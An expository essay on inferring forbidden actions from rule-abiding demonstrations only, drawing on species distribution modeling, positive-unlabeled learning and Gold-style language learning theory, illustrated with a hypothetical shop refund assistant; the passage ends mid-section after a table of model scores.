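# Learning what is forbidden from positive examples only, with lessons from species distribution modeling

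## Learning rules from rule-abiding examples, in AI and in ecology

An AI system can learn a job by imitating records of people who did it properly. These records contain no examples of rule-breaking, so a system that has to stay within the rules must work out what they forbid from what the records leave out.

A hypothetical shop trains an assistant to handle refunds, using a log of 1,000 staff actions. The actions are looking up an order, refunding a card, issuing store credit, and passing an odd case to the manager. All 1,000 are within the rules, and none is an export of the customer list. The assistant is technically able to export that list, and a muddled request will eventually make doing so look useful. Nobody can tell from the log whether that would be a violation, because the log would be the same if a strict privacy rule forbade exports, if exports were allowed but didn't help with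 refunds, or if staff exported the list every Friday from a program the log doesn't cover.

### Terms

A *demonstration* is a recorded action, or sequence of actions, by someone who keeps to the rules. Each line of the shop's log is a demonstration. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids some states or actions, whatever reward they bring. If the shop allows refunds only to the card that paid, refunding a different card is forbidden even when it would delight the customer. Many constraints exist only in people's habits. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) gives the example of drivers, who keep an implicit minimum distance that shifts with the traffic and even the weather. Because real constraints are hard to write down mathematically, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues,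 2020) infers them from the behaviour of an agent that obeys them.

The shop's log is *positive-only data*, meaning that it contains permitted ("positive") cases and no labelled forbidden ones. Ecologists call such data presence-only. For comparison, the shop could draw a *background sample* from all available cases, permitted or not. It might generate 10,000 random commands that its software would accept, including exports and absurd refunds, and leave them all unlabelled. The *base rate* is the share of available cases that are permitted. The shop doesn't know this share and can't find it by counting lines in the log.

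The assistant can make two kinds of error. A *false permission* treats a forbidden action as allowed, as when the assistant exports the list and causes a privacy breach. A *false prohibition* treats a permitted action as forbidden, as when the assistant refuses to split a refund between the two cards used for the purchase. The shop allows this, but it never came up in those 1,000 actions. Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since an assistant that does nothing commits no false permissions.

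People in AI safety came across this trade-off independently of ecology. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an early forum post, describes a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom and is given only examples of good burritos. The post proposes keeping the machine's output close to the distribution of burritos that people ordinarily make. It acknowledges that many unnatural ways of making burritos are probably harmless, and that a machine that avoids them all could end up unable to act.

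### How ecologists map a species

A *species distribution model* is a statistical model that uses sightings and environmental conditions to predict where a species can live. *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (Beery, Cole and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The modeller collects observations with their locations, looks up environmental measurements for each location, and fits a function that turns those measurements into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Many users interpret the score as habitat suitability. Applying the function to every cell of a grid gives a map. Because a typical model takes temperature and rainfall as inputs rather than latitude and longitude, it can score valleys that nobody has visited, and it gives the same score to two distant valleys with the same conditions.

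Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem" for presence-only data*, work through a simple case. The species is a tree, *Angophora costata*. The sightings are 721 records, which park rangers accumulated over 35 years in a region of 86,000 square kilometres near Sydney. Local experts suggested five environmental variables: minimum temperature, maximum temperature, annual rainfall, the number of fires since 1943, and an index of wetness. The basic form of the model is

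$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number of records per square kilometre at a place, the $x$'s are the measurements there, and the $\beta$'s are weights that the fitting procedure chooses to match the sightings.

Warton and Shepherd then added squares and products of the variables. Squares allow for a tree that does best at a middling temperature, and products allow heat to matter differently in wet and dry places. The additions improved the model a good deal, lowering its score from 5,364 to 4,401 on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises extra terms. The best version did not include wetness. The map has its highest values near the coast and just north of Sydney, around 0.05 to 0.2 expected records per square kilometre.

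A model of the shop's log would have the same form, with the refund amount, the days since purchase and the presence of a receipt in place of temperature and rainfall. Products of these variables would matter here too, because if the shop forbids only large refunds without a receipt, neither the amount nor the receipt alone identifies the forbidden cases.

The Sydney map, however, shows the density of records, which depends on where rangers look as well as where the trees grow. Warton and Shepherd point out that the cluster north of Sydney may be partly due to a large city being nearby. Beery and colleagues warn more generally that the score from a species distribution model is typically not the probability that the species is present. For the refund assistant, a high score would similarly mean that staff often did something like the proposed action and that the software logged it, but a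 rare action can be just as permitted as a common one.

### Why true absences are scarce

The rangers' records don't list places where the tree does not grow, and such lists take a lot of work to make. A confident sighting is enough to show that a species is present, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the observer may have missed it. To document absences properly, someone with training has to visit a site and record every species there, and even then some uncertainty remains.

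Presence-only records far outnumber surveys that also record absences. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assembled a global test set for species distribution models, covering 5,771 plant species. For training, they had 89.8 million presence-only records, mostly from volunteers, at about 30 million distinct locations. For evaluation, which required real absences, they had 53,336 vegetation plots with complete species lists, from what they believe is the largest public collection of its type. That is more than 500 locations with sightings for every surveyed plot.

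Sightings are plentiful but uneven. Arens and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 7% of the Earth's 5-kilometre grid cells contain any record, and they report that records are concentrated near roads and in richer countries. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, call this observer bias because people visit and record some places more than others. It is a form of *sampling bias*, uneven recording that makes some permitted cases rarer in the data than in reality.

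Arens and colleagues give a useful way to take a low count apart. They define the *sampling effort* for a species as the share of grid cells in its range that contain at least one record of any species. Its *relative prevalence* is the share of those visited cells where someone recorded this particular species. The number of cells with a record of the species is then

$$\text{sampling effort} \times \text{relative prevalence} \times \text{size of range}$$

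and a small number can come from any of the factors. Even a low relative prevalence is ambiguous, since observers may neglect a common grass and photograph every edelweiss.

Tracking logging effort also helps with the customer list. If the shop logs only what happens on the refund screen, its logging effort for exports is zero, so a count of zero exports carries no information. If it logs every program on every staff computer and still finds no export in 1,000 actions, that is some evidence that exports are forbidden, though it could also be that nobody needed one.

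| Ecology | Learning from demonstrations | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Demonstrated action | A logged refund to the original card |
| Site | Available action | Any command the software would accept |
| Unsuitable habitat | Forbidden action | Exporting the customer list, if a rule forbids it |
| Survey effort | Logging | Which programs and which shifts the log covers |

### The statistical problem underneath

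Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this shared problem *positive-unlabeled learning*, which means training a classifier on labelled positives and an unlabelled set that mixes positives and negatives. Several treat the ecological and machine-learning versions as the same problem. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (Sang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also calls such data "presence-only" and works through two cases. One uses species records with a background sample. The other uses a European survey about undeclared work, in which a "yes" is a labelled positive, and a "no" or a refusal to answer is unlabelled because people lie. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) applies a single definition to species habitats, medical studies whose healthy control group includes undiagnosed patients, and video sites.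 A user who did not click on a video may dislike it or may never have noticed it, an ambiguity close to that of the unexported customer list.

The obvious shortcut of counting everything unlabelled as negative causes significant bias and poor predictions, according to *High-dimensional Multi-class Classification with Presence-only Data* (2023). *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for ecology, where a location without a sighting is unlabelled rather than a confirmed negative.

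A short equation shows why the problem is hard. Write $g(x)$ for the distribution of features among permitted actions, $h(x)$ for the distribution among forbidden ones, and $\pi$ for the base rate. The background sample then follows

$$\pi\, g(x) + (1-\pi)\, h(x).$$

If the log is a fair sample of permitted actions, which is already a generous assumption, it gives $g$, and the background sample gives the whole mixture. Sang and colleagues show that these data cannot determine $\pi$ or $h$ without further assumptions.

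Suppose a shop permits 80% of available actions, whose features follow $g$, and forbids the other 20%, whose features follow $h$. A stricter shop permits only 50%, also with features that follow $g$. Of its forbidden actions, 60% follow $g$ and 40% follow $h$. The stricter shop's background is $0.5g + 0.5(0.6g + 0.4h) = 0.8g + 0.2h$, the same as the first shop's. Any log and background sample therefore fit both shops equally well, however large they are. This situation could plausibly arise if the stricter shop forbids refunds to customers under investigation for fraud but its log has no column for investigations, so that a forbidden refund looks identical to a permitted one.

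Ecologists have borrowed from machine learning to deal with this. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone (2022), in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, cite a survey in which about half of species distribution papers used presences with a background sample. They adapt a positive-unlabelled method by the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto to estimate prevalence, the ecologists' word for the base rate. Their estimate requires extra knowledge, for instance that the species is certain to be present at the most suitable sites. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (2024) likewise describes species records as a machine-learning problem with only positive samples. Modellers commonly handle this with pseudo-absences, unlabelled sites that stand in for the missing negatives.

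In AI, Peng and Billard apply positive-unlabeled learning to constraints, and believe they were the first to do so. Their positive examples are the states in the demonstrations. To get unlabeled examples, they train a program to maximize reward and collect the states it passes through, some permitted and some not. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) constructs its data the same way.

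In one of Peng and Billard's simulations, a point robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10, but walls stand 6 units to either side of the centre. The 20 demonstrations stay between the walls. The reward-seeking program starts with no information about the walls and runs past them, so the region beyond appears in the unlabelled data but never in the demonstrations, and the classifier learns to mark it as forbidden. In another simulation, with an irregular obstacle, parts of the learned boundary remain wrong because six demonstrations cover too little of the space. Peng and Billard attribute this to the task itself, which they think no method can fully solve without prior knowledge of the constraint. That seems right, given the equation above.

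### How far the comparison goes

Peng and Billard cite research in robotics and machine learning but none in ecology, and no published work seems to apply ecologists' methods directly to learned prohibitions. The mixture equation holds in both fields, but the rest of the comparison is an analogy that is weak in some important places.

Unlike trees, shop staff have aims, so a clerk who passes up an easy way to save time gives a hint about the rules that no tree can give. Ecologists can also list the available sites, as Warton and Shepherd did by covering their whole region with 86,227 grid points. Nobody can list everything that an assistant with a database and an email account could do, so any background sample of actions is partly a matter of taste. Peng and Billard used reward to choose their background sample, which makes it rather different from random points on a map.

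The consequences also differ. A seed that lands on unsuitable ground usually dies, while a forbidden export works and harms the customers. However, the shop's owner knows at least some of the rules, while an ecologist has no one to ask about a hillside. Ecology is therefore most useful here as a source of warnings and candidate methods, each of which needs its own test before a shop relies on it.

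The shop would develop its refund assistant in roughly this order. It first decides what the assistant has to learn, since handling refunds without breaking a rule may take less knowledge than recognising every violation. It then finds out why exports and other actions are missing from the log. This helps it choose a method for inferring prohibitions and a cut-off that turns the method's scores into yes or no. Next, it decides where the result applies, because a log from one branch in spring may be a poor guide to the online store at Christmas. It also needs a permissive or restrictive default for actions that still have no evidence either way. Finally, it has to test the assistant without any recorded violations.

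## Staying within the rules and recognising violations: what can be learned

The shop could want two different abilities from its refund assistant. One is to keep finding permitted actions, such as refunding the original card or passing the case to the manager. The other is to tell whether the shop forbids a proposed action, such as splitting a refund or exporting the customer list. Finding a permitted action is easier, since anyone who can sort all actions into permitted and forbidden can also pick a permitted one. Theoretical computer scientists have recently shown that, in a standard model of learning from positive examples, a learner can eventually produce new permitted cases under almost any set of possible rules, but can only rarely work out the boundary between permitted and forbidden cases.

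### Gold's model

E. Mark Gold introduced the model in 1967, in *Language Identification in the Limit*. Part of his motivation, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles recount in a survey of the field, was the question of how children learn to speak. A *language* in this model is any set of strings, and the strings can stand for anything, including a shop's actions. Learning is a game against an adversary:

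1. Both sides know a list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite, as long as it is *countable*, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K.
3. At each step the adversary shows the learner one string from K. It may choose any order and repeat itself, but every string in K must turn up eventually. It never shows a string labelled as invalid.
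4. After each string the learner guesses which candidate is K. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

The learner *identifies K in the limit* if, from some step onwards, all its guesses are correct. It doesn't have to detect that it has reached that step.

Suppose the hidden rule sets which whole-dollar amounts staff may refund. The permitted amounts could be any finite set, such as {20} or {5, 10, 50}. A learner can learn any of these sets by always guessing exactly the amounts it has seen so far. Once the adversary has shown every permitted amount, the guess is right and stays right.

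If the list also includes one infinite candidate, the set of all whole-dollar amounts, no learner can identify every candidate, whatever its computing power. The adversary starts by showing $1 over and over. At some point the learner has to guess {1}, because if the adversary shows only $1 forever, {1} is the truth. As soon as the learner makes that guess, the adversary switches to repeating $2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then to $3, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps repeating the current amount, and the learner never identifies the finite set of amounts shown. If the learner makes every expected guess, the adversary ends up showing every amount, so the truth is the infinite set, but the learner has guessed a wrong, finite set infinitely many times.

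The trap works because positive examples can refute a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too broad, since every example from K also fits the broader guess. In the shop, this means that examples can show that something the learner thought was forbidden is allowed, but never that something it thought was allowed is forbidden.

### When identification is possible

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify. Every candidate $L$ needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set $T$ of strings from $L$ such that no candidate $L'$ satisfies

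$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

In words, no candidate that contains the whole tell-tale fits strictly inside $L$. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares the tell-tale to a fingerprint. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared in the examples, the learner can guess $L$ without the risk that the truth is a narrower candidate inside it. The learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales.

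A finite set of refund amounts is its own tell-tale, but the set of all amounts has no tell-tale, because any finite subset of it is itself a smaller candidate set.

A more realistic rule would be a cap on refunds. If the shop certainly has a cap, in whole dollars, then a refund of exactly that amount is a tell-tale, and the learner can guess that the cap is the largest refund so far. But adding one sensible possibility, that the shop has no cap, makes identification impossible, because every finite list of refunds also fits some cap. Gold had already shown that identification fails for the *regular languages*, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.

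### Producing permitted actions without knowing the rule

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's game but changes the goal. After each example the learner outputs a string, and it succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output is a string from K that the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid. The candidates must all be infinite, so that the learner never runs out of new strings. The learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but not whether it belongs to K. Under these conditions, one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of candidates.

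One of their examples uses sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some start at a particular number and run upwards for ever, while others run for ever in both directions. Identification fails because whenever the learner settles on a starting point, the adversary can show a number just below it. Generation is still easy, because after seeing 10 and 13, the learner can safely output 16, 19 and 22, which belong to every candidate sequence containing 10 and 13.

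The learner succeeds by sticking to strings that all the remaining candidates share. Similarly, if two readings of a shop's policy differ only over whether staff may export the customer list, a refund assistant can refund cards without anyone deciding which reading is right.

If the surviving candidates share nothing beyond the examples already shown, the learner has to risk outputting a forbidden string. At step $t$, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method takes the first $t$ candidates on the list and removes any that don't contain every example shown so far. A surviving candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every earlier survivor. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before it, and the learner outputs a new string from the last and smallest.

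Early outputs may well be invalid, but the errors eventually stop. Any earlier candidate that fails to contain K is missing some string of K and drops out when the adversary shows that string. After finitely many steps, K is critical and remains so. From then on, the smallest critical candidate is either K or a subset of K, so everything the learner outputs is valid, although the learner never detects when this point is reached.

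### What generation costs

The method keeps its outputs valid by giving up breadth. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) calls this "mode collapse", because the outputs come from an ever-smaller part of K. For example, an assistant could satisfy the theorem by issuing store credit for $1, then $2, then $3, and never refunding a card. Each action would be new and permitted, but customers would be angry.

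*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* shows that this trade-off is inherent in the problem, so better algorithms can soften it but not remove it. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a way to cover a positive fraction of K for every countable collection. But they also show that generation with this coverage tolerates only a finite number of contaminated examples, while plain generation works for every countable collection if and only if the share of contaminated examples shrinks to zero. If a steady 1% of the actions in a log broke the rules, even plain generation would no longer be guaranteed for every countable collection, although it would still be possible for some.

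Safe generation can also require many examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any finite collection of candidates, some fixed number of examples is enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, calculated how large that number can get. It can be large when candidates have a large but finite overlap. If two candidates share exactly a million strings, the adversary can show those million, and any further string is missing from at least one of the two.

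One of their constructions uses two languages of strings over a numbered set of symbols. The first language allows each odd-numbered symbol at most once and requires each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second swaps odd and even. A string belongs to both languages only if it uses every symbol exactly once. With ten symbols, there are 3,628,800 such strings. Although each language can be described in one sentence, a learner that has seen all of these strings still has no new string it can safely output.

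Regular languages can require more examples. Arenas and colleagues prove an upper bound of $a^{s^n}$ examples for $n$ languages over an alphabet of $a$ letters, where a machine with at most $s$ internal states can recognise each language. With two letters, ten states and three languages, the bound is $2^{1000}$. They also construct families of languages that need nearly as many examples as the general bound allows. For context-free languages, whose grammars allow nesting such as brackets within brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples, even for two candidate languages. The proof turns a computer program into two grammars that share $2^t$ strings if the program stops after $t$ steps, and no general method can tell whether a program will stop.

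These are worst cases, and a refund policy is probably much easier to learn than a grammar chosen to be difficult. Still, generation also needs less memory than identification. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) finds that generation is possible in polynomial space, while exact identification requires exponential space.

### Recognising a violation

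*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) is about judging outputs rather than producing them. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. In the paper's version of Gold's game, K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of everything a particular model would output. A detector sees true statements one at a time and may ask whether a given statement belongs to G. It must decide whether all of G lies inside K, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the correct answer.

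They prove that a detector exists for exactly those collections that a learner can identify. Showing that every identifiable collection has a detector is straightforward, since a learner that has identified K can compare G with it, checking a few more statements at each step.

In the other direction, a detector would give Gold's learner a way to reject guesses that are too broad, which it otherwise lacks. The learner gives the detector each candidate that fits the examples so far, as though it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate broader than K, and an example eventually rules out any candidate that leaves out part of K. From some step onwards, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is K.

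Karbasi and colleagues write about truth, so applying their theorem to rules is an interpretation. It seems safe, because the proof treats K only as a set and doesn't rely on its members being true. If K is the set of actions the shop permits and G is the set of everything the assistant might do, a hallucination becomes a violation. An auditor who has only examples of proper conduct then has no general method for telling whether anything the assistant might do is a violation.

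The theorem concerns the whole repertoire. For a single action, the crude policy of treating it as forbidden until it appears in the log succeeds in the limit, because under the model every permitted action eventually appears and no forbidden action ever does. But at any given date, this policy allows only what staff have already done, so it wrongly forbids every permitted action that hasn't come up yet.

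With labelled violations, the result reverses. Suppose the adversary must present every possible action, permitted or not, and label each one correctly. The detector reports no violation until an action in G is labelled forbidden, and then it reports one. If G contains a forbidden action, the adversary eventually presents it, so the detector succeeds for every countable collection, even without the list of candidates.

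Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The theorem supports that practice only loosely, since it assumes that raters judge everything a model could output, while human raters judge a tiny part of it. Karbasi and colleagues don't establish how many negative examples a reliable detector needs, and experiments would have to show how much a few labels help in practice.

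### When useful actions can also be harmful

Having only some of the negative examples may not help at all. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a game with two hidden sets that can overlap, a target language K and a harmful language H. An adversary shows strings from both and labels each with the set it came from. The safe strings are those in K but not in H. In a shop, K might be everything that solves a customer's problem and H everything that exposes personal data. Emailing a customer's full order history to a courier could belong to both.

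Anastasopoulos and colleagues first prove that a learner cannot, in general, identify the safe set. In their proof, the strings are integers, and K turns out to contain all of them. Every candidate for H contains the even numbers from zero upwards and no positive odd numbers. The candidates differ in which negative numbers are harmful: none, those from −1 down to some limit, or all of them.

Gold's trap still works when the learner sees labelled harmful examples. The adversary gradually shows every number as a member of K, and the even ones also as harmful. Once the learner guesses that all the negative numbers are safe, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful. Once the learner guesses that everything from −2 down is safe, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on. If the learner stops making such guesses, the adversary stops revealing harmful numbers and the learner stays wrong,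 but if it keeps making them, it is wrong infinitely often, because all the negative numbers turn out to be harmful.

This doesn't contradict Karbasi and colleagues, because the labels carry different information. If "permitted" means in K and not in H, the two schemes label the four kinds of action as follows.

| Kind of action | Complete labelling, as in Karbasi and colleagues | Examples from two sets, as in Anastasopoulos and colleagues |
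|---|---|---|
| In K only | Permitted | Shown as a member of K |
| In both K and H | Forbidden | Shown as a member of K, and sooner or later as harmful |
| In H only | Forbidden | Shown as harmful |
| In neither | Forbidden | Never shown |

Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the last row, noting that the harmful examples need not include every string outside the safe set. But in their proof K contains every number, so the last row is empty, and the impossibility comes from the overlap between K and H. The learner may see early on that −7 is in K, but it can never tell from this whether −7 is safe.

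Safe generation is also hard. The learner must output new safe strings, or a special signal if there are only finitely many safe strings or none. In the shop, the signal might be handing the whole job to the manager. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that such a learner could be used to solve Gold's problem. It could try to produce a string that belongs to one candidate but not another, which would show whether the first lies inside the second. Gold's learner could then put the narrower candidates first and avoid guesses that are too broad.

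The argument assumes that the safe generator becomes reliable on all pairs of candidates by some common time, which its definition does not guarantee. A direct construction in the same paper avoids this assumption and is more convincing. At each stage, infinitely many safe strings seem to remain. If the generator never produces one, the adversary chooses K and H so that they do remain, and the generator has failed to produce a safe string when it could have. If it does produce one, the adversary reveals more of both sets and sets up the next stage. If this goes on forever, H ends up covering all of K, so each of those seemingly safe outputs was harmful.

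This problem does not arise when every action in the log is within the rules. The examples then come from the safe set itself, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies directly. The harder result matters when the log records what worked and nobody checked whether it was allowed.

Some overlapping cases are also manageable. If only finitely many strings in K are harmful, the adversary will eventually have shown all of them, because it has to show every string in K. After that, a generator that outputs only new strings from K can no longer output a harmful one. Safe generation is also manageable when every possible pairing of K and H leaves infinitely many safe strings. In that case, Anastasopoulos and colleagues have the learner combine the smallest plausible K with the largest plausible H. Their practical lesson is that a very broad definition of harm can itself make safe generation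 intractable.

### From the theorems to a real log

Shop staff don't arrange their work to mislead a learner, as an adversary who picks the order of the examples can. But random order alone doesn't make detection possible, since Karbasi and colleagues state that their results carry over to examples drawn at random. Knowing how often things happen would help much more. If the shop knew that staff who were free to export the customer list would do so in one action out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance of seeing no export in 1,000 actions would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the absence would be strong evidence of a prohibition. The learner in Gold's model has no such figure, and neither does the shop.

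The learner in this model also lacks most background knowledge about which rules are plausible. Such knowledge can help a great deal. In *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful*, Shinohara proves that positive examples are enough for a restricted kind of logic program, which can still define a very wide range of languages, if the learner knows a limit on the number of axioms in the program. The restriction on the axioms' form matters as well as the limit on their number, because a single rule, "No refunds above the cap", was enough to prevent identification when the shop might have had no cap.

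Some cognitive scientists argue similarly that if children are never told which sentences are ungrammatical, they must have innate knowledge that stops them from settling on too broad a language. Johnson (2004) reports that Gold's theorem is often thought to be the exact mathematical form of this argument, although views differ about what the theorem shows. A shop is in an easier position than a linguist because its owner can tell the assistant some of the rules.

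Success only in the limit is a more serious weakness for anyone with 1,000 examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee sets no bound on how many examples success will take, and *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) points out that eventual success gives no control over errors within a finite period. Identifying the rule can require an unbounded number of examples even with two candidates. Suppose that the shop either permits everything or permits everything except exports. A learner that assumes exports are forbidden until it sees one will be right in the limit. This is a simple case of choosing the tightest rule that fits the data. But no fixed number of export-free actions guarantees that the assumption is correct. Generation needs no examples here, because the assistant can always do something other than export the list.

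The model assumes, too optimistically, that every permitted action will eventually appear among the examples. Even the crude policy of forbidding whatever hasn't appeared relies on this assumption. If a log doesn't cover the program that staff use for exports, the assumption fails however long the log runs.

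## Finding out why an action never appears in the data

The shop's log could contain no exports for four reasons: a rule forbade them, the staff had no use for them, the staff couldn't make them, or the log didn't record them. Their absence is evidence of a rule only to the extent that the other three reasons are unlikely, so a developer has to investigate those reasons before training anything.

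### Four reasons for a gap

Ecologists have a similar list for a species that is missing from a place. *Interpretation of Models of Fundamental Ecological Niches and Species' Distributional Areas* (Soberón and Peterson, 2005) gives three conditions for a stable population. The species must tolerate the climate, soil and other physical conditions. It must have the other species it needs, such as food plants or pollinators, and no predator, disease or strong competitor that keeps it out. It must also have been able to reach the place. If $A$, $B$ and $M$ are the regions that meet the first, second and third conditions, the species lives where all three overlap, $A \cap B \cap M$.

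Soberón and Peterson's example is *Baronia brevicornis*, a Mexican butterfly with a single food plant, an acacia. The acacia grows in only part of the region whose climate suits the butterfly, and the butterfly may never have reached some valleys that have both the climate and the acacia. They warn against using such valleys as pseudo-absences when the aim is to learn which climates a species tolerates, because this would train the model to classify a suitable climate as unsuitable.

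*The uncertain nature of absences and their importance in species distribution modelling* (2010), by Jorge Lobo, Alberto Jiménez-Valverde and Joaquín Hortal, sorts absences into three kinds. An *environmental absence* means the conditions don't suit the species. In a *contingent absence* the conditions are suitable, but something else keeps the species away, such as a barrier or a competitor. In a *methodological absence* the species is there, but the surveyors missed it. Only environmental absences show what the species cannot tolerate. Similarly, among the actions missing from the data, only the forbidden ones show what the rules are.

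| Reason for the gap | In ecology | In the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Environmental absence: the winters are too cold | A privacy rule bars exports |
| Unrewarding | Contingent absence: the food plant doesn't grow there | An export does nothing to settle a refund |
| Impossible for the demonstrator | Contingent absence: a mountain range blocks the way | Staff accounts have no export button |
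| Unrecorded | Methodological absence: nobody looked, or somebody overlooked it | Staff export the list from a program outside the log |

The analogy with species distribution modeling is weakest for impossible actions. A mountain range's location doesn't depend on whether the valley beyond it suits a species, but the shop's owner may have removed the export button because exports are forbidden. The button may also be missing because the cheaper version of the software never had one. The reason matters a good deal for an assistant that can export data directly from the database, and the developer can only learn it by asking.

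An action can also be missing from the data for several reasons at once. If the developer discovers that exports never help with refunds, their absence from the log is no longer evidence of a privacy rule, but the rule may still exist. An innocent explanation for a gap therefore doesn't show that the action is permitted.

Knowing what staff gave up by not taking an action can help distinguish forbidden actions from unrewarding ones. Identifying actions that were taken but not recorded requires knowing how the log was made. Ecologists have studied the problem of missing records most thoroughly, because uneven recording distorts nearly all their data.

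### Records mix behaviour with recording

Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, describe uneven recording with a *thinned point process*. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the number of trees of some species per square kilometre near a place $s$. Each tree there enters the database with probability $b(s)$, independently of the others. The database is then a thinned-out copy of the forest, and the expected number of records per square kilometre is

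$$\lambda(s)\, b(s).$$

For the shop, $\lambda$ would be how often staff take an action in given circumstances, and $b$ would be the share of those actions that the log records.

Fithian and colleagues estimate from data on 36 species of eucalypts and their relatives in southeastern Australia that $b$ falls from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to about 3 in 10 million in rugged country inland. If two stands of the same tree were equally dense, one could therefore have 10,000 times as many records as the other.

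Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the product $\lambda b$. If the trees were twice as common everywhere and observers half as likely to record each one, the records would follow exactly the same distribution. Fithian and colleagues write the product in logarithms as

$$\log(\lambda b) = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma + \delta z,$$

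where $x$ stands for the environmental variables and $z$ for variables that affect recording, such as the distance to a road. The records determine the sum $\alpha + \gamma$ but never the two numbers separately, so they cannot give the total number of trees. They can give $\beta$, the relative preference for one environment over another, provided that $x$ and $z$ are distinct.

In practice $x$ and $z$ are often correlated. For example, most people in the region live near the coast, and many climatic variables also change with distance from it. A very large dataset could in principle still separate the effects of two variables that are strongly but not perfectly correlated. But if one variable affects both the trees and the observers, as when rough terrain makes both scarcer, no number of presence-only records can separate the two effects.

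An experiment with an invented species shows how much damage uneven sampling does. In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) gave the species a preference for moderate conditions in Ontario and simulated observers who visited the south more often than the north. They trained two models on 200 presences. One also received the absences the observers recorded, and the other received 10,000 random points from the whole province.

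The model with absences stayed close to the truth even when observers visited southern sites 100 times as often as northern ones. The map from the model with random points only weakly resembled the truth at a ratio of 50 to 1. Extra visits to the south add absences as well as presences, so the proportion of visits that find the species stays about right for each set of conditions. Random points don't reflect where the observers went, so they don't offset the extra presences.

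### Giving the comparison the same bias

The refund log has the same problem if the shop logs far more by day than by night. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 entries are from the day and 100 from the night, and staff issued store credit 18 times by day and twice by night. The developer compares these with a background of 1,000 generated commands, half with daytime timestamps and half with night-time ones.

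| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Times staff issued store credit | 18 | 2 |
| Per background command | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Per logged action | 2% | 2% |

Store credit makes up 2% of logged actions on both the day and night shifts, but the log contains only a ninth as many actions of every kind at night. Measured against the even background, store credit therefore looks nine times less acceptable at night, and an assistant trained on this comparison might refuse it to anyone who asks then.

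Two cases are little evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for the night-time rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If staff issued store credit at a true rate of 2%, a log of 100 night-time actions would contain no cases about 13% of the time. At the same rate, the chance of finding none in 900 daytime actions is about 1 in 80 million. Luck might therefore explain a night-time log with no store credit, but a daytime log with none would need another explanation.

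In general, the comparison cases should have the same recording bias $b$ as the positives. The positives then follow $\lambda b$ and the comparison cases follow $b$, so $b$ cancels when a model compares them. Phillips and colleagues prove that a model trained this way still ranks places correctly by the probability that the species is present.

The proof assumes that, among places with the same measured conditions, observers are no more likely to visit the ones where the species lives. A plant that thrives on disturbed ground beside roads would break this assumption unless the model includes disturbance. The shop would break it if staff turned on detailed logging only for difficult customers, who are also the most likely to get store credit, and the log had no column for difficulty.

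Ecologists seldom know $b$, so Phillips and colleagues estimate it from the records of similar species. In their method, called *target-group background*, they choose a *target group* of species that people observe by the same methods, such as all birds, and use every place with a record from the group as the background. A record of any bird shows that a birdwatcher was there and could have recorded the species in question.

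They tested the idea on 226 species from six regions, with between 2 and 5,822 records per species and a median of 57. For each species they trained four kinds of model, each once with 10,000 random background points and once with the target group. They tested the models on separate surveys with genuine absences. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random occupied site above a random unoccupied one, so guessing scores 0.5.

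| Model | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |
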